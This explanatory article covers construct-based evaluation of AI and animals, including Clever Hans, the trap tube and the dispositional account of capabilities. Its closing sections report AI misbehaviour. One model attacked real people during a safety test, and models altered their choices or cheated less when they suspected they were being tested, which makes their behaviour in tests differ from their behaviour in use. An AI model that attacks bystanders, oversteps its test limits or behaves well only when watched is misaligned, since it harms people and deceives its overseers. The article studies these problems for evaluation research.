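# Construct-based evaluation: inferring capabilities from behaviour and predicting performance in new situations

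## From what a system did to what it can do

Construct-based evaluation treats the test results of a person, animal or AI system as evidence about an underlying property, such as working memory or the ability to track hidden objects, and then uses that property to predict what the same subject will do outside the test. The approach comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out its logic for tests of personality and aptitude. Researchers who study animal behaviour have also long faced the problem of inferring abilities from behaviour, and AI researchers took it up later. In AI, evaluators more often report the share of a fixed set of questions that a system got right.

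If a system answers 42 when asked for the sum of 17 and 25, it will presumably give the same answer when asked again. Whether it can also add 4,817 and 2,925, or total a restaurant bill, depends on how it arrived at 42, and one correct answer isn't enough to tell. The system may have used a procedure that works for any two numbers, or it may have stored many sums, including this one. Someone nearby may also have given the answer away, as happened with a horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

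### The terms

A construct is a property that researchers infer from patterns of behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that ascribing a construct to a person means saying that the person will act in a certain way in a certain situation, with some stated probability. One example is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and do something with it. Psychologists probe it by showing people a list of digits and asking them to repeat it backwards. Repeating the list in order requires only storage, but reversing it also requires people to reorder what they have stored. Adults manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave both tasks to six openly available language models from 2024. All six repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly,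 but the smaller models became less accurate at reversing lists longer than 15 to 20 digits.

Each list in such a test is an instance, meaning one question or problem. The demand of an instance is how much of a given capability it requires, and here the number of digits is a rough measure. The evaluator has to set the demand without looking at how the tested system performs, because if demand were based on the system's failures, the claim that it fails on demanding instances would be true by definition.

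A capability is a construct that describes how a system's chance of success changes as a task demands more of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines it as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks, where monotonic means that having more of it never lowers the chance of success. For example, one could measure a model's capability at reversing lists by the list length at which it succeeds half the time, then use that length to predict how it will do on lists of 25 digits, even if nobody has tested it on any. A system's capability profile is the set of these levels, one for each capability.

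Performance, a narrower notion, is what a system scored on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. Those conditions can affect the score a good deal. De Langis and colleagues built 30 versions of each prompt, differing in wording, punctuation and spacing, because language models' answers shift with such details. A score from one version might not hold for another.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way as incentives and circumstances vary. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. To succeed on a given instance, a system's propensity must fall within a certain range, so it can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, on some reading benchmarks half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage,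 so a system that tends to answer beyond what it knows loses points however well it reads.

A confound is a feature of a task that lets a system succeed without the capability being tested, or fail despite having it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a mathematics test on which students often misread the questions. A low score may reflect poor reading, and anyone who attributes it to poor mathematical ability will make bad predictions about those students. A system that cannot calculate can also score higher if it has stored the answers.

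Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test result as a measure of the named construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to forecast sweating in that situation, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The two readings predict different results when the threat is to the students' money rather than their grades. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which is evidence against the ambition reading.

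Why bother with the construct at all? Cronbach and Meehl's answer is practical. A counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has ever computed a correlation with test X, and only what is known about anxiety in general reaches that far. The same holds for AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that users and policymakers do not much care how a system scores on any one mathematics benchmark. They want to know about mathematical reasoning, which many benchmarks claim to measure. (Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a capability is; one account treats it as a disposition, like fragility.)

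### The inference in four steps

Inferring a capability from behaviour takes four steps: observing the behaviour, stating rival hypotheses about what produced it, finding a variant of the task for which the hypotheses predict different results, and running that variant and revising the hypotheses.

Two mechanism hypotheses could explain why the system answered 42. A mechanism hypothesis proposes what process or rule produces a behaviour, and so implies something about behaviour elsewhere. The *procedure* hypothesis is that the system can add any two numbers, and the *recall* hypothesis is that it has stored common sums. Asking for 25 plus 17 doesn't help distinguish them, because a system of either kind will probably get it right. A sum of two long, arbitrary numbers is a discriminating variant, a changed version of the task on which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. A transfer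 test is similar. It keeps the principle of a task but changes the appearance, as when experimenters give an animal that has learned to avoid one trap another trap that looks different.

The revision can be done with numbers. Suppose *procedure* and *recall* start out equally credible, at 0.5 each. On the long sum, *procedure* gives success a probability of 0.9 (even a good adder slips) and *recall* gives it 0.3. The system succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of *procedure* is

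0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

If the system had failed, the probability of *procedure* would have dropped to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. In this set-up, a failure is more informative than a success. The success also raises the predicted probability that the system will get another sum of the same kind right, from 0.6 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had asked for 25 plus 17, and that success had a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses. The probability of *procedure* after a correct answer would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, the same as before, and it would still be 0.5 after a thousand such successes. The update depends only on the ratio between the two predicted probabilities, so a long run of correct answers can provide less evidence than the answer to one well-chosen question.

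These probabilities are only as reliable as the list of hypotheses. Suppose the evaluator adds a third hypothesis, *cueing*, on which somebody is giving the system the answer. All three start out equally probable, and *cueing* also predicts success on the long sum with probability 0.9. After the success, *procedure* and *cueing* each have a probability of about 0.43, and *recall* has 0.14. The success is evidence against *recall*, but it doesn't help the evaluator tell *procedure* from *cueing*. An evaluator who left out *cueing* would have given *procedure* a probability of 0.75.

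Even a careful experiment can stop short of the third step. De Langis and colleagues gave six models a version of the flanker task, in which the model must respond to the letter at the centre of a string and ignore the letters around it. The models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the central one, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they called for the other response. This drop suggests weak inhibition, a poor ability to hold back a misleading response, but De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have had trouble with the idea of a centre. Marking the target letter with a symbol, so that its position no longer matters, would distinguish between the two explanations. They recommend looking for converging evidence from experiments with different designs, since any single result may be an artefact of the task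 or the materials.

### Over-attribution: the horse that answered questions

An evaluator can credit a system with a capability it lacks (over-attribution) or deny it one it has (under-attribution). The standard example of over-attribution is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and seemed able to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. Experts on animal behaviour vouched for him.

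Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports the experiments that settled the matter. In the basic version, no person present knew the answer. For addition, the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Then they repeated the problem with both men knowing the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner did not know the answer | Right when the questioner knew |
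|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The right-hand column is the evidence that had impressed people, but it can't show whether Hans could add, because a horse that can add and a horse that reads its questioner should both do well there. The two should perform differently in the other column, where Hans performed like a horse that reads its questioner.

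It was still unclear what sort of help Hans was getting. Von Osten believed that Hans's hearing was so keen that he could pick up a question spoken only in the questioner's head, and his tests seemed to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong; when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers under both conditions, and did just as well when he did not say the question in his head at all. He then tested whether Hans was watching the questioner. If so, Hans should fail whenever he could not see the questioner, even if the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and asked a question from one side, then stepped into view and asked it again. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner and 50 of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions,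 so discomfort does not explain the failures.

The prediction held, but the result depended on classifying the trials carefully. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of those. Counting these doubtful trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have put Hans's success rate without sight at about one half.

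Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner unintentionally bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Hans did have a remarkable capability, but it was reading these movements rather than working out the answers. We should therefore expect him to answer well on any subject, but only when he can see someone who knows the answer.

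Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that researchers were still submitting animal studies to journals in which the person who knew the right choice also watched the animal choose. Reporting that the experimenter looked straight ahead does not rule out unintentional cues, since von Osten, the owner of the horse Clever Hans, did not know that he was moving. Beran recommends that whoever sees the response not know what it should be.

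### Under-attribution: the dog and the container

Object permanence is the knowledge that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In the harder of the usual tests, called invisible displacement, an experimenter puts a reward into a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows that the container is empty. A subject that can work out where the reward must be will look behind the screen, but dogs often do not. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, present this as a fault in the test, because the container distracted the dogs and they followed it instead.

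The key evidence comes from a 2014 study by Müller, Riemer, Range and Huber, which used such a container in *visible* displacements, where the dog can see the reward arrive at its hiding place. The dogs still did worse. That version doesn't require the dog to imagine an unseen movement, so the container itself must have caused the drop in performance. Failure on the original test was therefore poor evidence that dogs lack object permanence.

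The evidence on whether dogs have object permanence in the demanding sense is more mixed than the summary by Voudouris and colleagues suggests. A 2018 review, *In what sense are dogs special?*, recounts that early experimenters credited dogs with the highest level of success, while later ones mostly attributed the successes to associative learning. The review leaves the question unsettled. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Zentall and Pattison (2016) cite supporting evidence from a different kind of measure: dogs look longer when an object seems to have changed colour or size behind a screen. *People permanence*, a preprint, tested 75 pet dogs by having a person hide behind one of two screens. The dogs saw that screen move next to the empty one, and then saw that the person was no longer behind the original screen. They went on to find their owner, but only some of them found a stranger.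 An experimenter who had used only strangers might have reported a much weaker capability.

Language models have had the same kind of trouble with addition. Models from 2024 and earlier often failed to add large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues trace much of this failure to tokenization, the step that splits text into chunks before the model processes it. A common number such as 100 becomes a single chunk, while a long number becomes a string of chunks whose digits do not line up for adding. When researchers reduced this problem, accuracy rose sharply, so the failures alone did not show that the models could not add.

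### Scoring a prediction

Once evaluators have inferred a capability, they should be able to use it to predict how the system will perform in new situations. The predictions are usually probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that the system will solve a particular instance. Sometimes they come from an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether a given system will succeed on a given instance.

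The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower is better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the instances given 0.8 turn out to be successes.

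Calibration and discrimination can disagree badly. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 instances. A predictor that gives every instance 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one instance from another, so its AUROC is 0.5. Another predictor gives 0.51 to each of the 60 solved instances and 0.49 to each of the other 40. It ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are far too close to 0.5. Both predictors have a Brier score of 0.24, so a single figure is little help in judging what a predictor is good for.

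Performance is easier to forecast on questions that resemble the ones used to fit the predictor. It is harder to forecast out of distribution, on tasks or benchmarks that played no part in the fitting, but those are the situations evaluators want a construct for.

### How common the approach is

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers on testing AI into six groups. They classed 15 (12 per cent) as construct-oriented, 72 as benchmarking and 18 as what they call exploratory work. These shares are rough, because the team chose a sample meant to be representative and put a few papers in more than one group.

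In this scheme, benchmarking aims to compare systems by testing them all on the same standard instances and aggregating their observed performance, as with the image-classification test ImageNet. Construct-oriented work tries to measure something behind the scores, typically by modelling how behaviour varies with features of the task. One example applies psychometric methods to infer how able language models are at eighth-grade mathematics. Exploratory work starts from a hunch about how a system behaves and designs a few tests to support or refute it. A well-known example found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In exploratory work, researchers use the scores only to assess the hypothesis and do not usually go on to estimate a quantity that would carry over to other tasks.

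Burden and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory and construct-based evaluation overlap. Pfungst's work with Hans would probably count as exploratory, since he ruled out explanations one by one and never measured how well the horse read people. But stating rival explanations and finding a test variant that distinguishes between them is also how anyone would check that a measured construct is the right one.

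The share is small partly because construct-oriented tests require expertise in the subject and detailed mathematical modelling. They also often rely on theories of human psychology that may not fit an AI system. Traditional psychometrics also uses population-based methods, which estimate one test-taker's capability by comparing its results with many others'. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that AI has weakened that constraint because language models can cheaply rate how demanding an instance is from its text alone, and an AI system, unlike a person, can be tested on thousands of instances.

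*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) puts the approach to practical use. It draws capability profiles from existing benchmarks to judge which jobs an AI system suits. Those benchmarks are mostly text, so the profiles give the least information about non-text perception, long-range planning and tool use. The paper finds that current systems are weakest and differ most from one another in these areas.

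## The argument that a test score does not measure a capability

When a model gets 62.5 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark right, people tend to read the figure as a measurement of its mathematical capability. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that this is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capability is a disposition, a property of the same kind as fragility.
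2. A disposition is a relation between conditions and behaviour, so measuring one means finding out how the behaviour changes as the conditions change.
3. An average over a convenient set of questions does not recover that relation.
4. Therefore a benchmark score does not measure a capability.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Most of the problems are with the third premise, and how much they matter depends on what the score is used for.

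### Capabilities as dispositions

On the dispositional account, a capability is like fragility. Calling a wine glass on a shelf fragile means that it would probably break if struck hard enough, even though nothing is happening to it now. Colour is different, since anyone can see that an apple is red. Likewise, a model that is good at mathematics would probably answer hard questions correctly if someone asked them, including questions nobody will ever ask.

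A property of the object and a feature of its situation must together cause the behaviour, as the material of a glass and the force of a blow together cause it to shatter. An evaluator can find the force at which a glass breaks, or the number of digits at which a model starts getting sums wrong, without knowing how the cause works. But the evaluator must vary the right feature of the situation. Making the sums harder would have revealed little about Clever Hans, a horse whose success depended on seeing a questioner who knew the answer.

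Voudouris and colleagues write the relation as

p(v | π, θ)

Here p is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". The letter v stands for the behaviour of interest, such as producing the correct sum, and π stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits. The letter θ stands for the hidden properties of the system that combine with those features to produce the behaviour. The evaluator holds θ fixed by testing a single system, varies π, and records how often v occurs.

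The same formula describes propensities, except that the features in π describe incentives instead of the demands of the task. For example, whether a system can write a cyberattack depends on features such as how many separate weaknesses the attack must link together. Whether it will write one may depend on whether the user seems malicious, whether the prompt presents the attack as justified, and whether there are signs that somebody is watching. A system could be highly capable of writing such attacks and have almost no propensity to do so.

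Some task features affect both a system's ability to do the task and its inclination to do it as intended. A longer programming task is harder, but it also gives a system more incentive to take a shortcut. If failures increase with length, an evaluator would have to vary the length and the incentive separately to find out why.

### What the average hides

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging by imagining someone who wants to know the temperature of a cup of tea but has no theory of how materials respond to heat. This person gathers eight indicators: a piece of chocolate, two people's hands, and some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark. The person puts each indicator in the tea and records whether the chocolate melts, the hand's owner flinches, or the liquid passes the mark. Five of the eight respond, and the person reports that share, 62.5%, as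 the tea's temperature.

That figure carries some information, because hotter tea sets off more indicators, so the same eight would often show which of two cups is hotter. But a different set of indicators would give a different figure for the same tea, and nobody could work out from 62.5% whether the tea would cook an egg.

Benchmarks have the same problem, as a made-up case with numbers shows. Suppose system A solves 95 per cent of short addition problems and 30 per cent of long ones. System B solves 62.5 per cent of both, perhaps because it misreads the format of three questions in eight. Their scores depend on the mix:

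| Questions in the benchmark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Half short, half long | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Four-fifths short, one-fifth long | 82% | 62.5% |
| All long | 30% | 62.5% |

The two systems look identical on the first benchmark, but A looks much better on the second and much worse on the third, although neither system has changed. A score is an average of p(v | π, θ), weighted by how often each kind of question appears. We can't recover the probabilities from the average and the weights alone. Separate scores for short and long problems would solve the problem here, but only because we know that length is what matters.

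It can also be unclear what a test score measures. It may reflect the model alone, or the model together with its instructions, safety filters and tools. In uplift studies, where people attempt something dangerous with an AI system's help, the result may depend more on the people than on the system. Voudouris and colleagues also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and that over a quarter relied on questions chosen for convenience.

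### Four steps instead

Voudouris and colleagues propose that an evaluator should:

1. Specify the system. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the glass and the box together are not, and a model behind a filter is a similar case.
2. State a hypothesis about which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
3. Turn those features into scales and place each task on them before testing the system.
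4. Vary the features systematically and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The smallest unit is not always the right choice in the first step. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), who also treat abilities as dispositions to succeed, point out in *Just aware enough* that testing single drones reveals little about what a swarm can do.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or a surface instead of a percentage. It might show that a model handles long numbers but fails abruptly beyond six steps. An evaluator who wants one number can report the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. That number does not depend on which other systems were tested, unlike the results of some statistical methods that infer difficulty from failure rates.

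The procedure doesn't guarantee a good measurement. The paper's example of a propensity is meant to concern honesty under pressure, but the paper proposes recording whether the system gives disallowed advice. A system could reliably refuse to give such advice and still lie about other things. Even if evaluators varied the incentives carefully, the resulting curve would measure something other than honesty.

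### Tasks nobody has listed

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reach a similar position in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* by considering how to predict a system's performance. They contrast construct-oriented evaluation with task-oriented evaluation, which tests a system on tasks chosen in advance. Task-oriented evaluation suited systems built for one job, such as playing chess. A general-purpose system receives requests that nobody anticipated, such as the paper's example of a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Even BIG-Bench, with more than 200 tasks, cannot cover everything a doctor might ask of a medical assistant.

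They propose measuring properties that many tasks share. Spatial reasoning, for example, helps with navigating an unfamiliar building, recognising a rotated shape and drawing up plans for an engine. An evaluator who had measured it could say something about all three tasks without testing each one. Wang and colleagues go further, writing that one could "confidently predict" how a system strong in communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving would do as a medical assistant, even in forms of practice that do not exist yet.

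That claim is too strong. The evidence offered for it comes from people, whose school grades and job satisfaction psychologists can partly predict from cognitive ability and personality. This shows that constructs can predict new outcomes in humans, but researchers have to test AI systems to find out whether constructs do the same for them, and how far from the tested tasks.

A narrow deployment may not need a construct. Wang and colleagues themselves say that it is reasonable to test a driving system on driving, as examiners do with people. Similarly, a hospital that wants a model to sort discharge letters by department could draw 1,000 letters at random from its archive and check the model's answers. If the model sorted 930 correctly, the hospital could expect a success rate of between about 91 and 95 per cent on letters of the same kind. It would not need a theory of what makes a letter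 difficult, because the sample would contain easy and difficult letters in about the same proportions as the letters the model would sort in use.

This is a real exception to the argument, and it applies more widely than the driving example suggests. The developer of a general-purpose system can sample the tasks that users have already given it, even though nobody can list all the tasks it will be given. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes a method of this kind. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and uses them, before a new model is released, to see how that model would behave.

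Such samples still have limits because they describe past use, and a more capable model attracts new uses. If the hospital adopted a new form of letter, the old success rate might no longer hold, and staff would have no curve from which to work out the new one. Samples can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 letters has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. So the third premise holds as a claim about what an average measures, but for some decisions an average is enough.

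### The same answers, different capabilities

Inferring a capability from a model's answers requires assumptions, even when nobody disputes the data. To show how much these assumptions matter, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks. Some tasks were elementary, such as saying which of two words has more letters, while others involved spotting a sarcastic sentence or judging whether an argument was valid. Jo and Wilson gave each model 20 rewordings of every question. For comparison, they also gave it the original wording 20 times, since these models do not always give the same answer twice.

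A model's accuracy on the original wording of a task differed from its average across rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average across the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On a causal judgement task, the smaller of the two Gemma models scored higher than the larger one on the original questions but lower on the reworded ones.

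Jo and Wilson express the problem by adding a term to a standard model of test scores:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The observed score on question i is φᵢ, and θᵢ is the score the evaluator wants to know. (θᵢ is a score for one question, whereas θ in the earlier formula stood for the system's properties.) The shift caused by the wording xᵢ is s(xᵢ), and εᵢ is random error. Asking the same question repeatedly averages out εᵢ but not s(xᵢ). Traditional test theory leaves out the wording term and treats people's mistakes as random. For language models, the evaluator has to average over wordings too. That recovers θᵢ only if the rewordings are a fair sample of how people would naturally ask the question, and nobody knows exactly what a fair sample would be.

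They then interpreted the answers under four theories of capability. One theory takes the average score, and another gives more credit for success on harder questions. These two mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they sometimes led to different conclusions about a model's abilities. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate at two tasks, but the second theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

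The remaining two theories attribute success to specific skills, and their estimates differed more sharply, even though both were applied to the same answers. Under one, poor film recommendations implied weak social reasoning, because the theory included few other skills that could explain them. The other also included world knowledge, which accounted for much of the poor performance, so the models' estimated social reasoning was markedly higher.

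All seven models are far behind those of late 2026. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI models from 2025, rewording generally made less difference. It changed scores by up to about 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat more on a set of graduate-level science questions. Newer models may be even less sensitive to wording. That would not settle the disagreement over social reasoning, which came from assumptions about which skills the tasks require.

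Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may reasonably not care whether a score measures a capability. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are quick and roughly track what developers want. They accept this use, but argue that people other than the engineers usually end up quoting the scores as evidence of progress or safety, and then the unstated assumptions behind the scores matter.

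### What makes a problem hard for a machine

The four-step procedure needs a list of the features that affect success, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that for most capabilities there isn't one. Researchers do not yet know which features of mathematical problems make them difficult for language models, or which cues most strongly elicit deception.

This is probably the most serious practical objection to the proposal. An evaluator who chooses the wrong features will still get a curve, and it may look more scientific than a benchmark score while predicting no better. For example, tokenization could make one sum harder than another of equal length for an older language model, and a person reading the two sums would not see why. Number length would miss this difference, even though it seems an obvious measure of difficulty in addition.

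Voudouris and colleagues reply that early thermometer makers also worked with mistaken theories of heat but still improved their instruments. Because they had stated their assumptions, others could correct them. The comparison is partly fair, since a stated hypothesis about difficulty can be tested by using it to forecast results on new tasks and checking whether the forecasts beat a plain average. But thermometer makers had generations to make corrections, and they worked with substances that stayed the same. AI developers replace their models within months, and a feature that makes problems hard for one model may not matter for the next.

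Wang and colleagues warn against relying too much on human psychology, though it is the obvious source of hypotheses. People give much the same answers to a personality questionnaire when the order of the questions is reversed, but language models may answer quite differently, so it is doubtful that the questionnaire measures a stable trait in them. Psychologists also treat quick thinking as a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

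Wang and colleagues want to borrow the method. Researchers can start from a theory, whether or not it is about humans, and check whether its construct predicts what AI systems do. They can also start from data on many behaviours and look for groups that vary together. Some constructs will need new definitions. Emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, and Wang and colleagues suggest dropping that part for AI and keeping the ability to recognise and respond to other people's emotions. Results about human emotional intelligence then no longer apply automatically, so the evaluator has to show what the redefined construct predicts.

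### Extrapolating to forbidden tasks

The dispositional account could let evaluators estimate how a model would perform on tasks that are too dangerous to run, such as designing a working virus. Samples of ordinary use cannot provide such estimates. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant structure, measuring how success changes as the tasks become more demanding, and extending the curve to the dangerous tasks.

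Suppose evaluators rate a set of harmless planning tasks from 1 to 4, and a model succeeds on 95, 88, 73 and 50 per cent of the tasks at the respective levels. The odds of success fall by a factor of about 2.7 from each level to the next. If the pattern continues, the odds at level 6 are about 0.14 to 1, so the forecast success rate for a task rated 6, even a dangerous one, is 12 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond level 4 and that a 6 means the same for a dangerous task as for a harmless one. The 12 per cent figure may be far too high if making the virus requires practical laboratory knowledge that none of the harmless tasks called for, or far too low if the model has read a description of the crucial step. The forecast also covers only what the model can do when it tries. A model that always refuses would not succeed at all, but one that refuses only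 blunt requests might succeed when the request is less direct.

Voudouris and colleagues compare the method to the way engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it until it fails. The comparison helps their critics just as much. The standard test of tensile strength pulls a specimen until it breaks. Engineers can also estimate strength indirectly, from hardness for instance, but they trust the conversion because somebody has broken many samples of similar metal. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually have no comparable direct tests to check their estimates against.

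They can check part of the reasoning by leaving out the hardest harmless tasks, forecasting the results from the easier ones and then running the tasks. This will show whether the curve keeps its shape, but not whether harmless and dangerous tasks share the same demands, which Voudouris and colleagues call the main scientific challenge. Evaluators have a better chance of finding that out for cyberattacks than for biology, because they can stage realistic attacks on isolated machines. Even staged attacks can be dangerous. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on people who had nothing to do with the test.

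### Systems that suspect a test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suspicion of this kind has become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

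This makes it harder to infer behaviour in use from behaviour in a test. In the notation of the dispositional account, suspicion is one more feature in π, and a test can match real use in every other respect and still differ in this one. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 950 of 1,000 test runs. If it behaves well in all of the other 50, its true rate of bad behaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even those 50 runs are doubtful, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion may also become harder to detect, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

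The evidence is mixed on how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and they come from a single task.

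Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted their success in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the test was measuring.

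Developers could help by reporting how a model's suspicion affects its choices, as well as the suspicion itself. As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about whether suspicion made Mythos 5.2's choices better or worse, or by how much.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested does fairly limited damage to evidence about its capabilities. A correct proof is correct whatever the system suspected while writing it, although a failure might be deliberate. Propensities are harder to infer, because good behaviour under suspicion is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Bad behaviour is better evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking it seriously even when the model says that it believes the situation is simulated. This is partly because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. But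 the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found gives reason not to assume that the rate of bad behaviour will be the same in use as in tests.

Replaying real conversations should make a model less likely to suspect a test than an invented scenario would, and it also addresses the problem of unrepresentative questions. But user conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot use them, as OpenAI acknowledges. It is also hard to check from test data alone whether a model suspected it was being tested. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that even a method for reading suspicion from a model's internal workings needs validation against behaviour in deployment, which is what the evaluator was trying to predict.

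## The trap tube: what animals learn when they avoid a trap

The trap tube is a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its underside and a closed container, the trap, beneath the hole. An experimenter places food inside the tube, to one side of the hole, and gives the animal a stick. Pushing from one end moves the food out of the tube, but pushing from the other end moves it over the hole and into the trap, where the animal can't reach it. Since the early 1990s researchers have used the tube and its variants to find out whether animals that get the food understand what the hole does.

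Success on the original tube can't settle that, because the hole is in the middle. If the food lies to the right of the hole, the animal has to put the stick in at the left end, which is farther from the food, and push the food out on the right. An animal that always uses the end farther from the food will get it every time, even if it hasn't noticed the hole.

At least three mechanism hypotheses therefore fit a successful animal. Under the *distance rule*, it puts the stick in at the end farther from the food. Under the *avoidance rule*, it moves the food away from the trap without any idea of why traps matter. Under the *support* hypothesis, it knows that food falls when there is nothing underneath it. Three variants of the tube were meant to separate them:

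| Variant | Distance rule | Avoidance rule | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap moved towards one end, food just on the inner side of it | Loses the food | Gets the food | Gets the food |
| Tube turned over, so the trap is on top | Keeps using the far end | Keeps moving food away from the trap | Has no reason to prefer either end |
| A trap on each side of the food, only one of which works | Gives no guidance | Gives no guidance | Gets the food |

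### Capuchins and chimpanzees

In *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave the trap tube to four tufted capuchins that could already push food out of a tube without a trap. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three stayed at chance level. The fourth, Rb, got the food on 95 per cent of the last 60 trials.

When the experimenters turned the tube over, Rb kept using the far end. When they moved the trap off centre, Rb got the food on only 20 per cent of trials. A monkey confused by the new tube would have succeeded about half the time. Rb did much worse than that, so Rb must have been consistently doing something that no longer worked, and using the far end fits that pattern. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that Rb had learned a rule based on distance.

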